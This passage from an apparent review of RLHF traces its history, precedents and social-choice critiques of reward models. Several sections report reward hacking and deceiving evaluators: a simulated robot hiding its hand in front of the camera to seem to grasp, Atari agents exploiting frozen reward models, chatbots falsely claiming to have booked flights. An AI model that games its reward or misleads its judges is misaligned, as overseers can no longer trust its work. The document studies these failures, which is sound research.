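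In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote the optimal policy as π(y|x) proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), and used this formula to check how close their training came to the optimum. DPO later rearranged the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

The method still assumes that a single score per answer explains people's choices, so it has the same difficulties when preferences form cycles or groups disagree. In its basic form, it also learns only from pairs that people have already judged. A separate reward model can score new answers that the policy tries during training, which is useful but risky if the scores are inaccurate.

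### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still describe the standard framework for RLHF as training on example answers, then fitting a reward model, then applying reinforcement learning, with DPO as the most notable alternative. Lambert writes that in early 2023 much of the interest in the later stages of chatbot training was in RLHF, but that other methods now complement it.

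He divides the training that follows next-word prediction into three kinds. Instruction tuning uses example answers to teach the model to respond to questions. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF and DPO, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, so there is little reason to ask people to compare answers.

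Lambert's examples suggest that comparisons remain useful where no program can verify which reply is better. Someone panicking about a presentation could receive blunt advice to practise and stop overthinking, or a warmer reply with much the same content, and the better choice may depend on the person. He argues that preference training is still crucial for a strong model and that attempts to replace it with instruction tuning alone have repeatedly fallen short.

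A language model can also judge the answers in place of people, a method called AI feedback. Constitutional AI gives the judging model written principles to apply, and rubrics give it criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert's book covers these methods and treats the balance between human and AI judgements as a practical choice for developers.

It is hard to tell how the largest companies strike that balance because, as Lambert notes, much of the leading research stays inside them. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gave no weights for its reward signals. LMArena claims that leading companies use its evaluations to improve their models, which suggests that human comparisons still matter but does not show how much of the training data they supply. Comparisons may also influence models indirectly, because a language model that judges answers may itself have learned from human preferences.

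## What the safety aim changed

Companies adopted RLHF because it made their chatbots more useful, but Christiano worked on it for another reason. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) says that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want is to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected this approach to run into serious problems with very capable systems. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in those problems, because they thought the cost of human evaluations alone made the approach impractical.

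### The aim before the method

Between 2014 and 2016, Christiano wrote a series of essays on training AI systems with human judgement. In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, he describes an agent that predicts how highly its supervisor would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He argues that an agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and try to hide the problem, whereas an approval-directed agent whose supervisor rates actions carelessly would only behave carelessly, and people would probably notice.

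TAMER had chosen its actions much as Christiano's essay describes since 2009, for practical reasons. The 2017 method is further from the essay than TAMER is, because its agent maximises total predicted reward over time and may reach a high total through steps that nobody would have approved.

In *Efficient feedback*, also on Arbital, Christiano considers how much human judgement training requires. His example is a program that answers questions. If it learns by copying human answers, it will never do better than people on questions that are easy for it, or answer that it doesn't know something people consider common sense. People could score the program's own answers instead, but those answers change as it learns, so people would have to keep scoring new ones. Christiano proposes something close to the 2017 method. He suggests training an evaluator to predict the scores while the program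 is learning, and he also considers having the evaluator compare answers, because a comparison still makes sense after standards have risen.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote with four others, calls the general problem scalable oversight. One proposed approach is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of what it does and must infer the rest. The researchers suggested trying this on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. If the agent learned from few enough rewards, a person could supply them directly. They added that the technique would probably be useful even apart from safety.

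In 2017, Christiano and colleagues listed four requirements for their method. It should handle tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts teach the system, scale to large problems, and use little human feedback. Their introduction mentions concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, but a robotics company could have had the same four requirements without sharing those concerns.

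### Five design choices and their precedents

Earlier preference-based methods already saved human time, and they used far fewer answers than the 2017 team's. The team differed mainly in why it wanted to save time. Christiano argues in *Efficient feedback* that methods with more human involvement tend to be safer, but that developers will prefer other methods if people's time costs too much. If so, human judgement only has to be cheap enough to compete. This may explain why the team saw little reason to economise further once labour cost about as much as computing.

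They expected harder tasks to need more feedback. In 2017, Amodei suggested semi-supervised learning, or feedback that carries more information per answer, in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues complained that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of human time. Daniel and colleagues had made the same objection in 2014.

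Earlier work had also used non-expert judges. The people who trained TAMER to play Tetris did not have to play well themselves, and anyone who clicked a result in Joachims's search engine helped train its ranking. The 2017 paper cites Picbreeder, a 2008 project in which people evolved pictures together online. The most novel behaviours in the 2017 paper, such as the backflip, depended on the researchers' own judgements. In later safety work, Stiennon and colleagues moved away from casual judges by training theirs and checking their answers closely.

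The third choice, doing without hand-coded features, followed a general trend, as Christiano and colleagues note. They cite recent work that had scaled up inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning to large neural networks. Deep TAMER, another 2017 method, also learned to play a video game from complex inputs and human feedback. Akrour's robots had already learned without hand-picked features in 2011, though only with simple sensors.

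Akrour's method also collected new judgements throughout training. In COACH, the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, so researchers had little reason to ask what would happen after the person left. Christiano and colleagues did ask, and they blamed the endless Pong rallies on a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues describe a person's ability to correct bad behaviour during training as "a crucial part of any safety system". The earlier groups treated this ability mainly as a way to reach good behaviour.

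Finally, Fürnkranz, Akrour and Wilson had all used code to simulate human feedback. Christiano recalls that he, too, considered using only simulated feedback in 2017, until his manager, Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Because they used both kinds, the researchers could compare what the agent learned from each.

Ibarz and colleagues used this comparison to diagnose failures. If an agent trained on answers from code does badly, either the reward model doesn't fit the answers or the agent fails to maximise it. With a human judge, the person may also make mistakes or want something different from what the game rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalised the character's death but the game's score does not, which explains part of the poor result. People also tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent headed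 in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating something useless.

### Fooling the judge and fooling the reward model

OpenAI described a failure in its 2017 announcement. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera instead. The judges approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people estimate depth.

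Fresh judgements alone would not have solved the problem, because people looking at the same misleading picture would have kept approving. The reward model may have predicted their choices accurately. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* had already noted that a supervisor may rate an action highly because they don't understand it, and that an agent seeking approval might find such actions. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, chatbots exploited their simulated users in the same way by falsely reporting that they had booked flights.

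New answers from the judges can help when the reward model is wrong about what they want. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by taking the reward model from the most successful run on each Atari game, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

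When judgements continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues found only temporary reward hacking, especially when some answers were wrong. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips being compared, and the judge could mark it down. They concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari. But in most of their experiments, the answers came from code that read the game's score, so a misleading camera angle could not affect them.

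McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined why a reward model can work for the agent that helped produce it and fail for another. They used the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and a program that answered comparisons according to a known reward. They varied the first agent's practice between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They ran each condition ten times and trained five new agents on each reward model.

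More practice improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues think this is because a well-practised agent mostly produces clips of good running, so the reward model is trained on few clips of the stages between bad running and good. A new agent starts by running badly, which is where the reward model is least reliable.

They also built a small two-room world in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, and the reward model sometimes mistakenly assigned high rewards to places there. When they trained new agents on a single reward model, almost as many did substantially worse than the first agent as did substantially better. When they averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first, since the models seldom made the same mistake. The 2017 team also averaged several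 reward models, but it wanted them mainly for choosing questions.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward function. This matters to anyone who hopes to reuse a reward model with a stronger algorithm. Their tests were small, though, and extra practice did not significantly worsen the results in the two-room world.

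### How far to trust a score

To stop training before quality falls, developers need some idea of when it will fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

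They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. One way to optimise is to have the model write many answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The true score, counted from the original model's level, then follows

true score = d × (α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it follows

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

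The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the results. α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 6 answers gives a d of 1 and a true score of 0.75. The best of about 150 gives a d of 2 and a true score of 1, its peak. The best of about 22,000 gives a d of 3, and the true score falls back to 0.75, although the small reward model gives this answer the highest score of the three.

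Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The KL penalty, which many people regard as the main protection, had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. As in the Atari experiments, the stand-in judge had fixed preferences, so these curves do not measure harm from answers that mislead people.

Some results with people fit the pattern. Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human choices less accurately among answers that it scored highly, which are the answers that training produces more of. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a less certain example, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

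### Tasks that people cannot judge alone

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the problem of scalable oversight into two difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate at all. The reward model of 2017 addressed the expense, but it did not help a judge who cannot tell which of two long computer programs contains a security flaw.

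*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and colleagues, proposes using a reward model to create agents that behave as their users intend. For tasks that are too hard to judge, it suggests recursive reward modelling, in which the user first trains other agents to help with the judging.

Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write history books. Comparing two 400-page books takes weeks, and few readers could spot an invented quotation. But the user can compare two summaries of a chapter after reading it, or check whether a quotation appears in a source. So the user can train one helper agent to summarise chapters and another to check quotations, each with its own reward model, and then use their reports to compare whole books and train the writing agent. Once trained, that agent might help the user judge work on a harder task.

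Before the 2017 paper, Christiano described a similar scheme in slides from January of that year (Christiano, 2017). An expert trains a weak agent, the two then work together to find better decisions, and the process repeats. He names the result "hopefully_aligned_agent" in the slide's code. He lists semi-supervised learning and robust learning among the unsolved problems, so learning from cheap human feedback was one part of a larger plan.

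The plan works only if judging with help is easier than doing the task, and if the helpers are reliable. If the quotation checker misses one fabrication in ten, training the writer against its reports will favour the kind of fabrication it misses. Over-optimisation can then occur at every level, and the first helpers' mistakes can spread to everything trained with their help.

Using human evaluators to catch false videos, as YouTube does, works when someone is qualified to judge, whereas recursive reward modelling is for cases where nobody is.

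### Assembly, or different questions?

One view is that the 2017 work joined existing parts and added computing power. All five design choices had precedents, and the researchers named scale as their key contribution. Other groups were also close, including Nguyen and colleagues in translation and Sadigh and colleagues in driving, who both published that year. Somebody would plausibly have soon combined comparisons with deep reinforcement learning for purely practical reasons.

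On the other view, the aim changed what researchers wanted to find out. A company that has trained a good Pong player has no obvious reason to freeze the reward model and test whether a new agent can exploit it. Someone who only needs a better summary doesn't have to ask how to judge work beyond human ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scalable oversight had attracted effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but little interest from the wider field. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, and many of its members worry about risks from AI. This suggests that the motive affected which problems people chose, though it could also mean that other researchers thought scalable oversight unpromising.

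The safety aim also influenced the move to language. Christiano planned a language version for the first half of 2018 because he thought language models were the most important setting for studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with an older kind of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, wanted to start with RLHF and then have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In 2018, Irving started the larger team that produced the 2019 work on GPT-2.

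The two views differ less on reward hacking itself. Researchers who trained agents with praise had already seen them run in circles to collect it, and YouTube moved away from clicks after misleading thumbnails became common. People without a safety motive notice exploitation when it spoils their product. Ibarz and colleagues looked for it in agents that otherwise worked, and that search is the best evidence for the second view.

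### Was it good for safety?

Even if the aim led to new questions, the work may not have made AI safer. Christiano defends it by arguing that researchers must get a basic method working before they can study its failures or persuade others that those failures matter. More ambitious plans, including debate and recursive reward modelling, also need a way to learn from expensive judgements. But he also says that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

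Critics reply that RLHF made AI products more profitable and so accelerated dangerous development. In January 2023, Christiano answered that RLHF mattered little to companies' income, since training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. One commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. They estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano thought people were responding mainly to a free, convenient chat window and to several years of progress they had not noticed.

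The available comparisons do not settle this. InstructGPT's 73 per cent win rate over a model trained only on example answers is large for a method that supposedly works only slightly better, but it doesn't show how many customers a company would lose without RLHF. The commenter later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done the training badly.

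The two also tried to estimate the harm in weeks. Christiano agreed that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's AI investment, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. His critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. In a later footnote, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had saved AI developers a few days, but nobody has data that could test any of these numbers.

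Another reader of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* presented Christiano with a dilemma. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. This answers the dilemma as stated, but his case then depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

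He conceded a good deal on that point. The objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results with much smaller language models, and was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on something they could test with small models.

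## What the cases share and where they differ

By 2014, every ingredient of the 2017 method was in use, but few systems combined them all. The table compares the main cases on the six ingredients.

| Case | Comparisons | Latent score with noise | Score from features | Query selection | Policy trained on the score | Fresh judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone's crimes, 1927 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
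| Elo ratings, 1960s | Game results | Yes | No | No | No | New games, but no policy |
| Joachims's search engine, 2002 | Clicks | Score, no noise model | Yes | No | Sorting only | No |
| RankNet, 2005 | Pairs made from grades | Yes | Yes, neural | No | Sorting only | No |
| Bayesian personalised ranking, 2009 | Choices | Yes | Partly | No | Sorting only | No |
| Duelling bandits, 2009 | Clicks | Assumed, not fitted | No | Yes | Improved without a score | Yes |
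| TAMER, 2009 | Approval signals | No | Yes | No | Next signal only | Yes |
| Akrour's robots, 2011–2014 | Yes | From 2014 | Yes | Yes | Many steps | Yes |
| Adaptive judging of essays, 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wilson's clips, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inferred directly | Yes |
| Robots and Atari games, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes, neural | Yes | Many steps | Yes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings | Yes | Yes, neural | No | One scored answer per prompt | A few |

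None of the cases before preference-based reinforcement learning trained a policy to earn a high total score over many steps. Search engines and shops sorted existing items. TAMER's agent played whole games of Tetris, but it chose each action considering only the next feedback signal.

Scores computed by a neural network came much earlier. By 2005, RankNet used the same loss that chatbot reward models use now, and the idea of computing scores from features is older. As Sun, Shen and Ton recount in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1973 so that each score was a weighted sum of known characteristics. A sports analyst could then estimate a new team's strength from its players or funding before it had played a game.

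InstructGPT has fewer of the ingredients than Akrour's small robots. Lambert and colleagues point out that scoring only finished answers turns the task into a contextual bandit, in which a system sees a situation, acts once and receives a score. In that respect, training a chatbot is closer to ranking search results than to playing Atari, although a chatbot writes its own answers instead of picking from existing pages.

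### What the 2017 paper cites

Christiano and colleagues credit Bradley and Terry, Akrour's group and Wilson's group, and they also describe their formula as a special case of a choice rule by Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. Shepard's article, on how responses learned for one stimulus carry over to similar ones, appeared in the journal Psychometrika in 1957. The documented link between Christiano and colleagues' paper and mathematical psychology is therefore through Luce and Shepard, not Thurstone.

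The reference list also includes a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues on using preferences to control dialogue, so the idea of applying such methods to conversation appeared in print well before chatbots made it famous. It includes neither Thurstone's work nor any of the papers on learning to rank.

Later papers partly fill this gap, although their citations don't show what the 2017 team had read. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries credits learning to rank, and the 2018 translation paper by Kreutzer and colleagues, a separate group, cites Thurstone.

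The strongest connection to search is in the work of Akrour, whose first method used Joachims's ranking algorithm. Akrour's rule for choosing demonstrations also came from research on recommender systems. Essay marking shows only a resemblance to preference learning, and their shared use of the Bradley–Terry model is enough to explain it.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Nearly all these cases pool many people's answers and fit one score to each item. Thurstone conceded that this was a weak point. Lambert and colleagues list it among the presumptions of RLHF, meaning working habits that nobody has argued for. They add that economists still disagree about whether different people's preferences can be combined this way.

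Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. The minority who need the grant lose a great deal if they never hear of it. Suppose that the two groups value two possible answers as follows:

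| Users | Share | Answer that mentions the grant | Answer that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low income | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer that leaves it out wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. These results would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 to the students who need it, because a comparison records only which answer won.

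The result improves a little if the judges are inconsistent. If each person instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values, the well-off users choose the answer without the grant only 73 per cent of the time, because their preference is mild, and the low-income users almost never choose it. That answer still wins, but its overall share falls from 80 to 58 per cent, so the inconsistency provides some information about how much each group cares. If the well-off users valued it only half a unit more than the other answer, instead of one unit, the vote would be almost exactly even.

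### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's income or the instructions the judge was following. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each item by its average probability of beating another item in the set. The proof assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that each item can take any score. The result agrees with the earlier finding that, under these assumptions, the fitted order depends only on how many comparisons each item wins.

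Suppose that 60 judges rank three answers A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, for an average of 70 per cent. B gets the highest score even though a majority prefers A to both B and C. Without C in the data, A would come first. B is not clearly the wrong choice, since 40 judges put A last and nobody puts B last. But it seems odd that the order of A and B depends on which other answers were included.

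The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 judges falsely ranked B last, A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank items by their average utility if judges disagree in the same way about every item. This ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some items than others, as they do about the grant. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, even with unlimited data.

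Numerical ratings could recover people's average utility, because a least-squares fit to their utilities converges on it. But this assumes that a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another, and avoiding that assumption was a main reason for collecting comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving way to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They tested these ideas on a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained reward models on it and then used them to score pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for a model trained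 on both without labels distinguishing the two.

Their remedy gives each answer a spread, σ, as well as an average score, μ:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated errors and a separate spread for each item. A large spread marks an answer that judges disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution instead of its average. The rate of preferring harmful replies fell to 20.3 per cent, and to 13.4 per cent with a version that does not assume a normal curve. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than with the ordinary combined model. The test covered only the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

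### When everyone agrees and the score does not

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats judges as voters and examines whether the fitted scores meet two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer rank higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method return that ranking. In the earlier Borda example, the fit fails the second standard because it returns B, A, C when majorities support the order A, B, C.

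The first standard holds when every item can take any score, but Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. Their result covers a wide family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss and the kind of shortfall penalty that Joachims used.

A small example built from the three answers that open their proof shows how. Suppose a reward model scores answers on caution and clarity. Sixty judges weight these features at 1 and 1, and forty weight them at −2 and 1, so everyone likes clarity. Answers X, Y and Z have caution of 2, 1 and 0 and clarity of 1, 1 and 0. A fourth answer is a lightly edited X, with caution of 1.99 and clarity of 1.02. All 100 judges prefer the edited version to X. But when every judge compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives caution a weight of about 0.27 and clarity about −0.03, so the edited version scores slightly below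 X.

The judges split 60 to 40 on the other five pairs, and the two weights that fit those pairs best put the unanimous pair in the wrong order. This could not happen on Thurstone's scale, because each offence had its own score. A reward model uses shared weights, which make such reversals possible but also let it score answers nobody has judged. The reversal here is tiny, though, and the proof does not show how often reversals occur in real reward models.

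Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, based on how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote, that satisfies both standards. They describe it for judges who rank every answer, but say this is only to simplify the presentation and that paired comparisons are not a fundamental obstacle. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that accepts partial preferences and breaks the two standards less often than the usual fit. Near-copies of an answer can also shift the scores of the other answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent this.

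### How much satisfaction is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a policy can fall short of the best one for the average user. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, with a number β setting how consistently people choose. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

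(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. The formula gives 2.5, so for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the achievable average. The loss grows with β because judges who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel, as in the grant example.

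Ordinary RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, which is twice the minimum. When the policy may move only so far from the original language model, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues say that the fitted score describes a "mythical" user, and that the same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, whose scores are in effect Borda counts. These are worst cases for one prompt with unlimited comparisons, and real users may be much easier to satisfy.

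The method that reaches the minimum, about β/2 for large β, comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring either answer separately. The method then searches for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' separate scores. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the interest in such methods to cyclic preferences, which no single score can represent.

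If the policy is unconstrained, Nash learning chooses A in the Borda example, because A beats both of the others. It does not help the students who need the Pell Grant, because with only two answers it picks the one that wins most comparisons, as RLHF does.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. Nash learning does not distinguish between an answer that half the population loves and half hates and one that everybody finds acceptable, because both can have the same average win rate. They propose penalising variable or very bad outcomes, and report that this improved safety without significantly lowering the average win rate.

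### Does the formula matter?

Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry suits Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had taken part in about 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so its score cannot be estimated separately and must be inferred mostly from the answer's features.

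One paper argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. An ordinary classifier can do this by learning to tell answers that won their comparisons from answers that lost. The paper reports that this was a workable and more flexible alternative in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models.

A program that writes several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also needs the differences between scores, because their size determines how far the policy moves towards an answer. Using another formula also doesn't help much when judges disagree. Sun and colleagues state the usual assumption that each answer has one true value and that judges differ only by random biases around it. A classifier trained on the pooled choices of the college applicants would still learn to leave out the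 grant.

### Scores for items made to score well

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mostly build models to understand the world, with reinforcement learning researchers, who build systems to act in it. Psychometricians are like the economists in this respect, and this is the largest difference between the earlier cases and RLHF. Thurstone's scores did not change the offences he was scoring, but a reward model scores answers from a policy that has been trained to get high scores.

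School essays fall somewhere in between, because pupils also write to please whoever will judge them. But a pupil submits one essay and never sees the fitted scale, whereas training tests a huge number of answers directly against the score. Training can therefore over-optimise even a score that passed every check on ordinary answers.

Lambert and colleagues trace part of the problem to the history of reinforcement learning. Its methods grew out of control theory, where engineers could usually specify the best outcome, such as using the least energy. When researchers moved to language, they kept treating the reward as fixed and correct, even though people's preferences shift with time and context and there may be no best answer.

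### Which psychometric checks carry over

Reliability checks carry over best. Developers can divide the judges at random, fit a reward model to each half and see whether the two models agree on new answers. Unlike schools, they cannot check the reliability of each answer separately, because an answer usually gets only one comparison, far fewer than the ten per item that Kinnear and colleagues recommended in 2025. The new answers should come from the current policy, because agreement on old answers is weak evidence that the models will agree on those the policy produces as training continues.

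Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in utility that comes from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. This share has the same form as the reliability figure for essays. However, collecting more comparisons makes an essay scale more reliable but does not remove a real disagreement.

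High reliability can also hide disagreement between groups of judges. Two random halves of the college applicants would each be about 20 per cent low-income, and both would yield a score that leaves out the grant. Dividing the judges by income would expose the problem, but only if their incomes had been recorded.

Judge fit, which measures how surprising each judge's choices are under the fitted scores, needs more care. Exam researchers sometimes use it to find and remove careless judges. In the grant example, the low-income students would fit worst, because they nearly always make a choice that the pooled score gives a 42 per cent probability. Removing them would make the data look cleaner but would make the chatbot worse. It is better to treat a poor fit as a reason to find out what the judge wanted. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with people on roughly 60 to 75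 per cent of comparisons, which could reflect carelessness, real disagreement or a poor model. In 2026, Horwitz and colleagues kept such differences in the training objective instead of removing them, and the objective can apply their penalty across groups of annotators.

Linking designs put scores from different occasions on one scale by including some of the same items each time. LMSYS did something similar when it brought back an old version of GPT-4 to see whether voters had changed. Reward-model builders could include old answers in each new batch to check whether the judges' standards had drifted.

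Comparing only answers to the same prompt also leaves the scores for different prompts unconnected. Sun and colleagues find advantages in asking people to compare answers to different prompts, which would connect those scores. But the judges would then have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good recipe, and their judgments might not mean much.
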